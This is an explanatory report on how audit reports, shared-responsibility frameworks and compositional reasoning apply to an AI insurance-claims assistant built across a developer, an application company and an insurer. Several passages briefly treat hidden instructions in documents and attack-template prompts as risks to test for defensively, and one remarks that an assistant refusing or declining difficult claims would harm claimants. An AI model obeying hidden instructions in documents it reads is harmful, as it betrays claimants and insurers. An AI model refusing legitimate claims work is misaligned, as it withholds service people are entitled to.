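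The service auditor must state in the report that the organization can achieve its objectives only if its customers' controls work along with its own, and that the auditor has not evaluated the customers' controls. A published report on Xerox's managed print services uses the usual wording. The auditor writes that Xerox can meet certain criteria only if customers' controls also work, and adds, "Our examination did not extend to such complementary user entity controls."

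The auditor could therefore give the same clean opinion whether all the customers operated their controls or none did. The insurer has to supply the evidence that its own controls operated. For a carved-out supplier, it can at least ask for another company's report, but nobody else is likely to have examined how the insurer's claims handlers use the assistant.

Under ISAE 3402, the auditor judges whether the company has adequately described the controls its customers must operate. The description must list these controls separately, with the specific objectives that depend on each. The auditor may also read the company's standard contracts and consider what kinds of customers it has. If the auditor learned that most of the application company's customers were small insurers with two or three experienced handlers each, the auditor would have reason to question a design in which those handlers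 review every refusal.

### Necessary controls and general advice

Most control objectives don't need customer controls, because companies usually word their objectives so that they can achieve them alone. ISAE 3402 gives an objective set by a regulator as an example where this may be impossible. For the claims assistant, the application company could choose the objective "the assistant sends every recommended refusal to a handler's queue", which its own software can achieve. It could instead choose "no claimant receives a refusal that a qualified person has not reviewed", which is more useful to the claimant but depends on the insurer. A report may therefore list no customer controls because its objectives are modest.

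Companies also give customers a lot of advice that no objective depends on. To distinguish this advice from required controls, an auditor can ask whether an objective would fail if the customer ignored the instruction. The objective about qualified review fails if nobody reviews the refusals, but every objective could still be met if the insurer's staff never read the application company's newsletter on responsible AI.

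Accounting firms sometimes define customer controls differently. Wolf & Company's *Understanding Complementary User Entity Controls* separates them from "user responsibilities", which are specific requirements in a contract or service agreement. Naming administrators before using a software service is a user responsibility, while securing the building is a customer control if the customer keeps the provider's server there, because the provider cannot lock that building. In Wolf & Company's account, the auditor asks managers what they expect of customers and then reads the agreements and user guides. Expectations that those documents don't state will typically become customer controls.

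This is a practical way to find unwritten assumptions, but it could leave out some important written ones. Suppose the application company's contract requires the insurer to review every refusal. The objective depends on that review whether or not the contract requires it, and the requirement is not evidence that the insurer does it. The application company should still list the review in its report, because the risk staff who read the report may never see the contract.

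The opposite problem is a list so long that it shifts most of the work to the customer. The service auditor doesn't have to test the controls on the list, so the company has some incentive to add more. The objective "the assistant never causes a wrong refusal" would be almost worthless if it depended on the insurer redoing every claim.

Customers can also design some of the controls themselves. If the insurer writes its own rules for the assistant, the application company may be unable to state that the controls are suitably designed. ISAE 3402 says that without this statement, the auditor probably cannot give an opinion on whether the controls worked. In a different kind of engagement, the auditor could still test whether the company operated the controls as described.

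### Customers at the US Department of Defense

The US Department of Defense offers some evidence on whether customers do their part. A few of its agencies run services such as payroll and accounting for the rest of the department. In fiscal year 2024, eight of these service organizations had 27 SOC 1 examinations between them and served about 85 customers, according to GAO's *DOD Financial Management* (2025). (GAO, the Government Accountability Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

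GAO reviewed the department's SOC 1 reports for 2020 to 2024, which numbered between 25 and 30 a year, and studied eight closely. It chose seven that had not received clean opinions every year and one at random from those that had. It then interviewed officials, the service auditors and the five customers that used most of the eight reports.

Department officials told GAO that a customer's auditor may be unable to rely on even a clean report, mainly because the customer has not designed and put in place the controls that the report assumes. Sometimes the customer has not considered whether the controls in the report address its own risks, or cannot explain to its auditor how the service affects its business. The auditor then has to do more testing at the customer. GAO does not say how many clean reports went unused.

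The department's auditor first reported a serious weakness in its use of service organizations in fiscal year 2019, partly because customers were not monitoring the services or operating the assumed controls. In December 2024, only 43% of customers had a process for monitoring their service organizations. The comptroller's office, which oversees the department's finances, expected the other 57% to adopt one by the end of fiscal year 2025. It also requires every customer to submit a summary of its controls twice a year. Customers use the summary to record their own tests of whether the controls are well designed and working before their auditors arrive.

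The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Improvements Needed in the DoD's Planning for and Use of SSAE 18* (2024) assessed how managers planned for SOC 1 reports and whether customers had implemented the controls those reports assumed, and found that improvements were needed. The problem was still open in fiscal year 2025, when the department's table of material weaknesses listed two related to service organizations at both the start and the end of the year.

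Customers' failures can also affect the service organization's own audit opinion. Officials at one organization told GAO that it made accounting adjustments for customers that could not supply the supporting documents. It could not get a clean opinion until the customers fixed this. The application company could have a similar problem if it relied on insurers to report which refusals they later overturned. Without those reports, its control for detecting a decline in the assistant's accuracy would have little data.

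The department is the only major federal agency that has never had a clean opinion on its accounts, so its customers may be worse than most at this kind of work. But they have advantages that an insurer lacks. They belong to the same organization as their suppliers, outside auditors check their accounts every year, and a central office can order them to report on their controls. If many of them still had no monitoring process, an application company should not assume that its customers will read a list of controls and carry them out.

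### The Snowflake attacks

Customers can also suffer serious harm when they leave a protection off. Snowflake stores and analyses other companies' data in the cloud. In 2024 a group of attackers signed in to its customers' accounts, stole large amounts of data and tried to extort money. Snowflake and the security firm Mandiant notified about 165 customers that they might have been exposed, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

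The attackers used real passwords. Malware had collected most of them from computers outside Snowflake, some as long ago as November 2020. Computer Weekly reports that many of the infected machines belonged to contractors, who also used them for games and pirated software. Mandiant found that the affected accounts had three things in common:

- They did not use multifactor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity in addition to a password.
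- The stolen passwords still worked, in some cases years after the theft.
- The customers had not restricted sign-ins to trusted locations.

Snowflake and the firms that investigated maintain that nobody broke into Snowflake's own systems. Snowflake had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible because the three missing protections were all settings or habits that Snowflake had left to its customers. An auditor could have tested Snowflake's internal security thoroughly and found nothing wrong, even though an attacker needed only a stolen password to reach the customers' data.

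Snowflake responded by taking over one of these controls, multifactor authentication. CyberScoop's *As many as 165 companies potentially exposed in Snowflake related attacks* reports that soon after the attacks the company was "developing a plan to require" it. Snowflake then made multifactor authentication the default for password sign-ins in accounts created from October 2024, and announced that it would block all password-only sign-ins by November 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Snowflake Pledges to Make MFA Mandatory* links the decision to a pledge it had signed with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to make its products secure by design.

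Snowflake's move away from password-only sign-ins took longer than planned. Its *Planning for the deprecation of single-factor password sign-ins* set out phases that ran from September 2025 well into 2026. The guide distinguished people, who can add a second proof of identity, from programs that sign in by themselves and need a different method. In October 2025 the company moved the final deadline from August to October 2026 because customers had found the timetable too complicated, according to *Planejamento para a descontinuidade dos logins com senha de fator único*, the Portuguese edition of the guide. In *The New Strong Authentication Hub* (March 2026), the company still acknowledged that password-only access might suit certain uses.

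More than two years therefore passed between the attacks and the final deadline. Some of that delay came from customers whose systems depended on the old method. A default is harder to change after people have built on it, so an AI company could avoid much of this difficulty by setting the safe default before its first customers arrive.

### Usage policies and deployment guides

Foundation model developers instruct their customers through usage policies, which set the conditions for using a model, and deployment guides, which explain how to build a product on it. Common instructions are to have a person review high-stakes decisions, tell people when they are dealing with AI, limit what users can enter, filter inputs and outputs, and keep logs. For the claims assistant, each of these could become a customer control if an objective depended on it.

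| Instruction | An objective that depends on it | Evidence the insurer could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Have a person review high-stakes decisions | No claimant receives a refusal that a qualified handler has not reviewed | A record of the review behind each refusal letter |
| Tell people that AI is involved | Every claimant whose claim is refused knows that AI contributed and how to ask for another review | A sample of letters containing the notice |
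| Limit inputs | The assistant reads only the types of document that the application company has tested | The settings in force and a log of rejected files |
| Filter inputs and outputs | No letter reveals another claimant's medical details | Results of tests with invented records, and a log of changes to the filter |
| Keep logs | The insurer can reconstruct any disputed recommendation | The file, output and model version for a sample of complaints |

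Whether an instruction is necessary depends on the objective. Telling claimants about the AI is necessary if the objective is that they can challenge a decision. If accuracy were the only objective, it would be general advice, because it doesn't prevent a wrong refusal.

An instruction to "use a filter" also needs more detail. General safety filters look for broad categories such as hate speech, violence and sexual content. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) points out that they often miss problems specific to one application. Such a filter would probably pass a polite letter that mentioned the wrong person's diabetes.

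These instructions may not reach the company that has to follow them. The developer writes its policy for its customer, the application company, which doesn't decide claims and cannot review refusals. The application company has to pass the instruction on to the insurer, ideally as a customer control in its report, and explain what the insurer must do. If it just accepts the developer's terms and files them, no one will carry out the required review.

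### Making an instruction testable

Suppose the developer's guide tells customers to "ensure appropriate human oversight of high-stakes decisions". The insurer could claim to comply because a manager receives a monthly chart of refusals. Critics could reply that this isn't oversight of any decision, and an auditor couldn't settle the argument.

The application company can avoid this by writing the customer control so that an auditor can test who applied it, how, and how consistently.

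| Element | Testable version |
|---|---|
| Action | Before a refusal letter goes out, a handler reads the claimant's file and records reasons for confirming or changing the recommendation |
| Owner | The insurer's head of claims |
| Reviewer | A handler with at least two years' experience of that type of claim |
| Frequency | Every recommended refusal |
| Evidence | The reviewer's name, the times of opening the file and deciding, the reasons, and the version of the assistant |
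| Exceptions | The claims system holds any letter without a complete record and reports it to the head of claims within a day |

The insurer's internal auditor could test this control by drawing a sample of refusal letters and looking for the review behind each one. A sample drawn from the review records would miss refusals that were never reviewed, just as a sample of the developer's notices would miss model changes that were never announced. The recorded times also matter, because reading a file leaves no trace unless the system records it. ISAE 3402 notes that when a control leaves no trace to examine later, the auditor may need to test it at various times during the period.

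The precise wording also lets the insurer estimate how much staff time the control will take. With 500,000 recommendations a year, 8% of them refusals, handlers have 40,000 files to review. At 20 minutes each, this takes about 13,300 hours, or roughly eight full-time handlers working 1,600 hours a year. If the insurer assigns only three handlers, they have about seven minutes per file. It might be better for the insurer to acknowledge this shortfall before signing the contract than to find it later in the timestamps.

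Handlers who see hundreds of sensible recommendations may start to confirm all of them without paying attention, and complete records wouldn't reveal this. The insurer can check by adding invented files to the queue, each with a clearly wrong recommendation. If handlers confirm 20 out of 50, the review misses about 40% of such errors. The invented errors should resemble the assistant's real ones, since a handler who spots an absurd recommendation may still overlook a subtle one.

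### How a deployer can test its own application

The insurer can also test the assistant directly. Goh, Khoo and colleagues, mostly at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, developed a method for testing finished applications. They argue that most safety benchmarks cover only the foundation model, although other parts of the product affect its behaviour. They cite studies in which a model became less safe after developers let it search outside documents or slightly changed its standing instructions. The claims assistant uses both document search and standing instructions, which is another reason to repeat the developer's tests on the finished product.

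The method starts with a list of harms that matter for the particular use. Goh and colleagues contrast a maker of aircraft parts, for which a wrong technical answer could be dangerous, with a companion chatbot, for which hateful content is the greater concern. They advise organizations to consult their legal, product, technical and compliance staff, and to treat two risks as separate only if they need different remedies. The insurer's list might include refusals caused by unusual wording, payments caused by hidden instructions and letters that reveal private information.

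Testers then write inputs that resemble what real users would send, each aimed at one risk. The inputs should vary in form and difficulty and reflect local language. GovTech included prompts in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. The insurer could use phrases from complaints it has received, such as "my back went", which a developer in another country might never think to test.

The testers then send these inputs through the whole application and examine only the outputs. This suits an insurer that has no access to the model. The insurer would still need the application company to provide a test connection with the same model version, settings and filters as the live product. Otherwise it might test a different assistant from the one claimants use.

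Someone also has to judge the outputs, for example by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", using a specialized classifier, or asking another language model. Goh and colleagues found that a language model recognized refusals best across their two chatbots, but they recommend checking any automatic judge against human decisions. The safety score is the number of safe responses divided by the number of prompts.

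In a pilot, Goh and colleagues tested two public-facing chatbots before release. They wrote 1,600 basic prompts and turned them into 33,600 harder ones by adding templates for known attacks. The tests exposed risks early enough for the development teams to address them, and stakeholders became more confident in the chatbots. Goh and colleagues publish no scores, so the pilot is better evidence that an organization can run such tests than of how much safer the chatbots became.

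The claims assistant would need different scoring. GovTech often treats a refusal to answer as the safe response, which makes sense when someone asks a government chatbot for medical advice. But a claims assistant that recommended denying every claim would do serious harm, and one that declined to process difficult files could delay payments to the people with the most unusual injuries.

A better test would be for the insurer to take 500 valid claims, rewrite each injury description in less common words without changing its meaning, and compare the assistant's recommendations for the two versions. If 12 recommendations changed from payment to refusal, the wording alone would have affected 2.4% of the claims. If none changed, and the claims were a random sample, the insurer could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate for similar claims and rewrites was below 0.6%. Nobody would have to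 judge all 1,000 recommendations, but the test would miss any claim that the assistant wrongly refused in both versions.

The insurer should also look at each risk separately. Suppose it sends 1,600 test inputs, of which 100 contain hidden instructions. If the assistant handles 99% of the other inputs safely but only 70% of those with hidden instructions, its overall score is still about 97%.

There is no accepted pass mark. Goh and colleagues suggest using the first results as a baseline, reviewing the failures by hand and setting a limit that fits the organization's tolerance for risk. This is reasonable for a team improving its product, but an insurer that wants to use the test as evidence should set the limit before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose one it has already met.

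Goh and colleagues also warn that a perfect score doesn't prove there is no risk. A poor score may be tolerable if other protections, such as requiring users to log in, make attacks less likely. A staff login would give the insurer only limited protection, because claimants supply the documents that the assistant reads. The researchers worry that testing by application builders could shift the burden away from frontier developers, and say their method should complement the developers' own evaluations.

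### Who should carry these controls

It makes sense for deployers to operate these controls because they know how they use the product. The insurer knows which handlers are experienced, which refusals it later had to overturn and how its customers describe their injuries. A developer that imposed the same rules on every deployer would often get them wrong. A filter that removed all medical details would protect an online shop's customers but make the claims assistant useless.

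A deployer that knows the context may still lack the staff or skill to run a control. Many of the Defense Department's customers went years without a monitoring process, and most firms in the Bank of England's survey did not report deep knowledge of the AI systems they bought. Even if 95% of 1,000 insurers review their refusals properly, claimants at the other 50 go without that protection. A supplier that can build the control into its product covers all 1,000 insurers.

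The application company could program the assistant to hold every refusal letter until a named handler has opened the file and recorded a reason. The service auditor could then test that software once for all the insurers, rather than only assume that each one reviews its refusals. The developer could similarly switch on logging and basic filters for every new customer, but it could hardly enforce the review of refusals because it doesn't run the claims system.

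Settings can enforce some controls better than others, and no setting can make a handler think carefully. The insurer would still have to employ enough handlers, give them time and let them disagree with the assistant. Apart from any legal duties, only these controls belong on the customer's list. A short list is also more likely to get the attention of the insurer's managers than a long one that includes settings the supplier could have chosen itself.

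Some customers will need exceptions, as Snowflake found. After a flood, an insurer might want to suspend part of the review to answer thousands of claimants quickly. The application company could allow this for a fixed period, with a named manager's approval, and record each exception. It could then disclose in its report that, for example, 12 of its 300 customers had switched off the review step at some point during the year, which a standard list of assumed customer controls would not show.

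## Dividing the controls between developer, fine-tuner and deployer

So far, each company in the chain has written its own list of the controls it expects others to operate, and the lists may not match. The application company may assume that the developer tests for hidden instructions, while the developer's guide leaves that test to the companies that build on the model. Both could then get clean reports even though nobody ran the test. A single list covering every company would expose such gaps, and several organizations have tried to write one.

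### One accountable party for each component

The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers and names the parties responsible for each. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), a project of the standards body OASIS Open, approved the framework in May 2026.

| Layer | What it covers | Accountable parties in the claims example |
|---|---|---|
| Business and usage | Policies, industry rules, staff training | Insurer |
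| Information | Classification and protection of data | Insurer and developer |
| Application | The assistant's software and safeguards | Application company, and the supplier of any agent software it uses |
| Platform | Model serving, fine-tuning services, computing | Cloud host and developer |
| Model provider | Training data, the original model and its tests | Developer |

A layer can have two accountable parties, but each component should have exactly one. That party answers for the result, while others may do the work or support it. For example, the application company must build a way for people to stop an autonomous agent, but the insurer is accountable for the policy and training that govern its use.

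CoSAI illustrates the rule with a chatbot that reveals personal data after an attacker's instructions get past its safeguards. The developer is responsible for the model's weakness to such instructions and for documenting it. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems apart, and the application company for checking inputs and limiting the data the chatbot can reach. The company that deployed the chatbot is responsible for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot could access and having an incident plan. Several controls can fail in one incident, so a company cannot clear itself by pointing to another's mistake.

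The rule is harder to apply to the claims assistant. CoSAI grades AI agents from L0, for agents that only provide information, to L5, for those that act independently across several domains. If the assistant only displays a recommendation, it is near the bottom of the scale and the insurer keeps primary accountability. If it also drafts the refusal letter and sends it once a handler approves, it resembles L2, where accountability for the agent's behaviour moves to the application company. Adding these functions could therefore change which company is accountable for a wrong refusal. At L4 and L5, the application company and the agent software's supplier share accountability, despite the one-party rule.

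CoSAI also assigns responsibility for the text a model receives. When a customer buys a finished product as a service, the customer is responsible for what its users enter, and the application company is responsible for the documents the product retrieves. Responsibility for a repair estimate with hidden instructions could therefore depend on whether the handler uploads it or the assistant fetches it from the claims system.

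Fine-tuning is the most awkward case. CoSAI's table makes the model provider accountable for it and the application developer responsible for doing it. The model provider would answer for training on past claims that it may never have seen. This is reasonable if the application company fine-tunes through the model provider's service, because the provider can decide which data and methods to accept. It makes little sense if the application company downloads an open model and trains it on rented machines. However, CoSAI's definition of a model provider includes companies that significantly modify a model for distribution. On that reading, the application company is the model provider and answers for its own fine-tuning. The contracts should state which reading the companies have chosen.

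### A catalogue of controls with five roles

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organization, started from the controls instead of the layers. The first version of its *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) lists 243 control objectives in 18 subject areas and marks which roles own each one. The roles are the cloud provider, the model provider, the application provider, the AI customer and the "orchestrated service provider", which runs a platform for integrating and managing models. Each role has its own guidelines for operating and auditing the controls. The alliance published version 1.1 of these guidelines in June 2026.

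In this scheme, the insurer is the AI customer and the application company is the application provider. The application company would probably also be a model provider, because that role explicitly includes companies that develop and distribute fine-tuned models. It would then have to follow both sets of guidelines, which fits its position better than CoSAI's table does.

Many of the guidelines apply to "All Actors". Every party needs to carry out some controls, such as training staff or restricting access to systems, but duplicating others can do harm. Under the control on output monitoring, for example, all parties should capture and store every AI output. If the developer, the application company and the insurer all complied, three companies would hold copies of recommendations that discuss claimants' injuries. Keeping one full log, with rules about who may consult it, would protect claimants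 better.

Guidelines labelled as specific to one role can be identical to those for another. The text on encryption policy in the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* appears word for word in the version for customers. Both versions include an instruction to keep separate development, testing and production environments for model components, but an insurer that only uses a finished assistant has no such environments.

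### Schemes that leave the division open or add a party

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI, does not assign particular controls to developers or deployers. Three controls in its annex cover a company's dealings with other parties. The first requires the company to allocate responsibilities between itself and its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. The second requires a process for making sure that what it buys from suppliers fits its own approach to responsible AI. The third requires it to take its customers' needs and expectations into account. A company may leave out a control in the annex if it justifies the omission.

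This flexibility helps a standard that has to suit every kind of company. But the developer and the application company could each hold a certificate while their allocations contradict each other, because each certifier examines only one company. Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001* distinguishes the ISO document, which sets requirements for a management system, from the AI Controls Matrix, which is a framework of controls and assessments.

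In Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap*, Wickey Wang proposes a different division, with layers for model companies, product companies and the enterprises that use the products, plus a fourth for the teams that put AI into an enterprise's daily work. Wang argues that these developers and engineers make some of the most consequential decisions, often quickly and without a security review. At the insurer, this would be the team that connects the assistant to the claims system and decides which documents the assistant receives. Separating that team from the rest of the insurer is useful for assigning tasks, but not for an audit opinion on the whole company, since the insurer is responsible for its own staff. The extra layer matters more if the insurer hires a consultancy to do the work.

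### Who tests after a model change?

The schemes are easiest to compare on a single control. When the developer replaces the model in the claims assistant with a new version, someone has to check whether the assistant still works.

The Cloud Security Alliance describes this work in the most detail. According to its *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), the developer should check a changed model's outputs for errors, bias and lost abilities. It should also keep a set of representative prompts with their expected outputs, run each new version on them and investigate any differences.

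The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* say that the developer must next send a document, such as a "Model Delta Report", that summarizes how the new version differs from the old one in performance and bias. The application company must review it and then validate the model itself, for example by comparing the two versions or releasing the new one to a few users first. For the claims assistant, starting with past claims would be safer, because a limited release would still expose some real claimants to a faulty version.

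The insurer has responsibilities too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) advise it to write its testing requirements into the contract, ask for the test results before it authorizes a change, and keep a record of the versions it has accepted.

This sequence is sensible, but the duty to send the change report appears in the application company's guidelines and not under the same control in the developer's. The developer's guidelines do call for validation reports and benchmark comparisons in each change request, but a developer could keep those in its own records. The application company would still need a contract that entitles it to the report.

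| Scheme | Who owns the test | Who supplies evidence | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | The developer for the model, the application company for the finished product | Both, through model documentation and safety tests | The insurer's governance staff |
| AI Controls Matrix | Each provider for its own part, with the insurer approving major changes | The developer first, then the application company | An independent assessor at least once a year, and the insurer as a reader |
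| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever the certified company names | The certified company | A certifier, who examines the management system |
| Wang's proposal | The insurer's implementation team | Each layer, for its own controls | An outside auditor, in a SOC-style report |

The main disagreement is between Wang, who assigns change management and output validation to the people closest to the work, and the Cloud Security Alliance, which spreads testing along the whole chain. Testing at every stage catches more, but one company has to decide whether the new version goes live. For the claims assistant, that should be the application company. It can test the finished product for all its customers and keep the old version running if the new one fails, provided the developer still offers the old one. The insurer could still refuse the new version for its own claims.

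### Inherited controls in government cloud authorization

FedRAMP, the US government's cloud authorization program, records such a division more exactly. A provider traditionally documents its service against a catalogue of controls, more than 300 for a service of moderate sensitivity. For each control, it states whether it operates the control itself, leaves it to the customer, shares it with the customer or inherits it from another authorized service that its own service runs on. A customer responsibility matrix then lists what each agency has to do.

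An agency inherits a control when the provider operates it on the agency's behalf. With the locks on a data centre, for example, the agency records where the protection comes from and relies on the provider's assessment instead of installing its own locks. Multifactor authentication is usually a shared control, since the provider supplies the feature and the agency has to enrol its staff and require them to use it.

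A carve-out report is less precise than a responsibility matrix. It need not break a joint control into parts, and the supplier's matching duties appear in a separate report, if at all. A matrix puts all the parts in one row. For tests after a model change, the row could assign the developer to test the original model and send the results, the application company to test the assistant, and the insurer to approve it for each type of claim. If the application company's cell were blank, all three companies could see the gap.

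CoSAI borrows the idea in saying that customers inherit the controls over layers that a provider manages. HITRUST, which certifies security controls, discusses a similar arrangement between AI applications and model platforms in a draft, *Shared responsibility for… AI?*.

Inheritance suits some AI controls much better than others. Access controls protect every stored model in the same way, so the application company can inherit them from the developer. It cannot rely on the developer's test for hidden instructions alone, because it has to repeat that test on the finished assistant, so the responsibility matrix should mark the test as shared and specify the application company's part.

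A precise matrix is also useful only if people read it, and the audit of the Defense Department's use of FedRAMP services gives little reason to assume they will.

### Five objectives for the claims assistant

The table below divides responsibility for five objectives. Each has one owner, usually the company best placed to prevent or correct the harm. "Empty" marks something that nobody can currently supply.

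| Objective | Owner | Controls assumed of others | Evidence | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to misuse: hidden instructions do not change a recommendation | Application company | The developer tests each version and withholds any above its limit. The insurer blocks untested file types | Attack tests on the finished assistant. Empty: a failure rate against future attackers | The application company's auditor, for its own tests. Empty: an independent tester of the developer's results who reports to its customers |
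| Accuracy: the assistant rarely recommends refusing a valid claim | Application company | The developer gives notice of changes. The insurer reports the refusals it overturns | Results for each type of claim and tests with unusual wording. Empty: an accepted limit for "rarely" | The application company's auditor, if the report covers processing integrity |
| Privacy: no letter reveals another claimant's medical details | Insurer | The application company filters letters. The developer and cloud host keep customers' data apart | Reports on confidentiality or privacy, and tests with invented records | Each supplier's auditor, and the insurer's internal auditor for the letters |
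| Human review: a qualified handler reviews every refusal | Insurer | The application company's software holds each letter until a handler records reasons | Review records, and results from invented files with wrong recommendations | The insurer's internal auditor, and the application company's auditor for the software |
| Incident response: the insurer reconsiders every affected claim within 30 days of learning of a fault | Insurer | The developer warns its customers. The application company identifies the affected versions and tells the insurer | Incident records and joint exercises | Empty: a tester who can follow an incident through every company |

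Other choices of owner are possible. The insurer could own accuracy because it makes the final decision on each claim, but it cannot retrain the assistant or change its instructions, and the application company can do both. The insurer owns privacy because it holds the claimants' records and sends the letters, although it depends heavily on the application company's filter.

The cells are empty for different reasons. No method can predict the failure rate against future attackers, but a jointly chosen evaluator could test the developer's results if the developer granted access. The insurer and the application company could also set an error limit in their contract, perhaps one wrong refusal for every 1,000 valid claims. However, SOC 2 has no AI criteria in force, so their auditor would have no accepted standard for judging whether that limit was strict enough.

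Incident response is difficult to audit because each auditor sees only one company. Auditors could confirm that the developer sends warnings promptly and that the insurer reopens claims promptly, yet a warning might go unread at the application company for a month. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an annual simulation that involves everyone in the chain. A large developer could not rehearse with every customer separately, but it might join one exercise for the whole insurance industry. The alliance also advises customers to rehearse their response to an incident reported by an application provider. The insurer could do this alone, but the rehearsal would test only the last step.

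### From assignment to proof

Even a complete table would show only who should do what. CoSAI says its framework covers who is accountable and what evidence "demonstrates that accountability has been assigned", and leaves the consequences of failure to law, contracts and companies' own policies. One of the framework's measures of success for the first 30 days is that a company has mapped all its AI systems to the five layers, which the application company could do without running any tests.

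CoSAI does ask for stronger evidence later, such as quarterly tests of the controls that let people override an agent at L2 or L3. But in its example requirements for suppliers, cloud hosts and suppliers of agent software must provide a SOC 2 type 2 report, while no independent report is mentioned for model developers. They must provide documentation, lists of software components and the results of bias and attack tests. The insurer would therefore have only the developer's own account of the model, even though an auditor had given an opinion on the machines that run it.

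Wang would require model companies to produce the equivalent of a SOC 2 type 2 report on how they develop and release models. Wang argues that AI governance "remains a policy exercise" without third-party evidence. The proposal does not supply the criteria for such a report, and it may overstate what SOC reports achieved for cloud services, because many buyers do not closely examine the evidence those reports gave them.

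The Cloud Security Alliance has gone further by attaching an assurance programme, STAR for AI, to its AI Controls Matrix. *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* sets out two levels. At Level 1, a company answers a questionnaire about its controls and publishes the answers in a registry, with no outside audit. It can add an automated check called Valid-AI-ted, which the alliance first introduced for cloud services, where it uses a language model to assess the quality of the answers (Knowles, 2025, *Cloud Security Alliance launches Valid-AI-ted tool for STAR checks*). Such a check can find vague or incomplete answers, but it might pass a convincing description of a test that never took place.

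Level 2 requires an independent assessment. A company can extend an ISO certification or have an accountant perform an expanded SOC 2 examination. The alliance published its *Guidelines for CPAs Providing CSA STAR or STAR for AI Attestation Program* (2026) for the latter in March. The expanded examination adds AI-specific criteria to the usual SOC 2 criteria, according to the audit firm Coalfire's *Preparing for STAR Attestation in AI*. For the application company, this is probably the closest existing match to a service auditor's report on AI controls. Companies still set some important limits themselves. For example, the guidelines tell developers to enforce accuracy and fairness thresholds before they release a model, but do not specify those thresholds.

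Adoption appears modest so far. In November 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) announced that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach Level 2. Andesite, a security company, was only the third, in January 2026, according to BriefGlance's *Andesite AI Secures Cloud Security Alliance AI-STAR Level 2 Certification*. Security Boulevard's *Frameworks Don't Build Trust. Adoption Does* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Microsoft, Sierra and Zendesk had made submissions to the registry by May. In July, the registry began to recognize AIUC-1 certificates for AI agents, according to *Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026).

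These are small numbers, but the programme is only about a year old, and one large developer's entry can be useful to thousands of application companies. If the claims assistant's developer and the application company were both in the registry, the insurer could compare their answers to the same questions and look for controls that each company had left to the other, without asking either for a confidential report. At Level 1, however, no auditor would have tested those answers.

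## Whether separate assurances add up

Suppose every company behind the claims assistant has a clean report, and the insurer has matched the reports and found no unassigned control. The insurer still needs a separate argument to conclude that the assistant is safe, because each auditor examined one company and none gave an opinion on the combination. Computer scientists call this kind of argument assume-guarantee reasoning and have worked on it since the early 1980s.

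### The composition rule

In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part of a system comes with two statements, one of what it assumes about everything around it (A) and one of what it guarantees (G). Delahaye and Caillaud (2008), in *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts*, call the pair a contract. They had in mind industries such as aerospace and car making, where manufacturers had passed much of the design work to suppliers and were discovering errors late, when they put the parts together.

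A service auditor's report has the same structure. Its control objectives are the guarantee, and the supplier and customer controls it lists are the assumption. The table applies this structure to one objective for the claims assistant, that no letter reveals another claimant's medical details.

| Party | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A₁: nothing, for this objective | G₁: the model does not change without 30 days' notice |
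| Application company | A₂: the model does not change without notice, and each file holds one claimant's documents | G₂: letters contain no medical details from outside the file |
| Insurer | A₃: doctors put the right claim number on their reports | G₃: each file holds one claimant's documents |

Abadi and Lamport (1993), in *Composing Specifications*, give a rule for combining such parts. In the notation used here, the whole product guarantees G under an assumption A if three conditions hold:

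1. The guarantees G₁, G₂ and G₃ together imply G.
2. A and the parts' guarantees together imply every part's assumption.
3. Each part delivers its guarantee whenever its assumption holds.

The first condition holds in the example, because a letter that draws only on the file cannot reveal another person's details if the file contains none. The second holds too, since the developer and the insurer promise what the application company assumes. Only the assumption about doctors remains, and since no company in the chain can establish it, it becomes the assumption A of the whole product.

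Auditors test the third condition, one company at a time. Readers of the reports have to check the other two. A promise should count towards the second only if someone has tested it. If nobody has inspected the insurer's files, the application company's clean opinion gives no assurance about the letters.

That opinion would still be correct even if the assistant quoted two people's medical reports in one letter. Under Abadi and Lamport's definition, once a part's assumption fails, nothing the part does afterwards can violate its specification.

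The theory also includes a test for replacing a part. According to Delahaye and Caillaud, a new contract can replace an old one if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much. If the application company moved to a developer that promised only ten days' notice of changes, the insurer could not simply carry over its old conclusion.

### Adding up the chances of failure

Real guarantees sometimes fail. If the product fails on a claim, either some part broke its guarantee although its assumption held, or some assumption was unmet. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so:

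P(failure) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

Here pᵢ is the chance that part i breaks its guarantee while its assumption holds, and u is the chance that an assumption is unmet.

Suppose the developer's part fails on 1% of claims and the application company's on 2%, and that on 5% of claims the insurer doesn't do what the others assume. The product then fails on at most 8% of claims, the sum of the three rates, whether or not the failures are independent. If every one of these failures made the product fail, the rate would be about 7.8% if they were independent (1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95) and 5% if they coincided as often as possible.

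If nobody has tested whether the insurer does its part, u could be anything up to 100%, so 3% plus u sets no limit. That would still be true if the developer cut its own failure rate from 1% to 0.01%.

In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) reach the same result for agents controlled by language models. Their example is a care-home robot with three layers that check its plan, whether conditions in the building permit the plan, and its movements. Their most cautious limit is the sum above in another form, and they stress that strengthening one layer can't make up for a gap in another.

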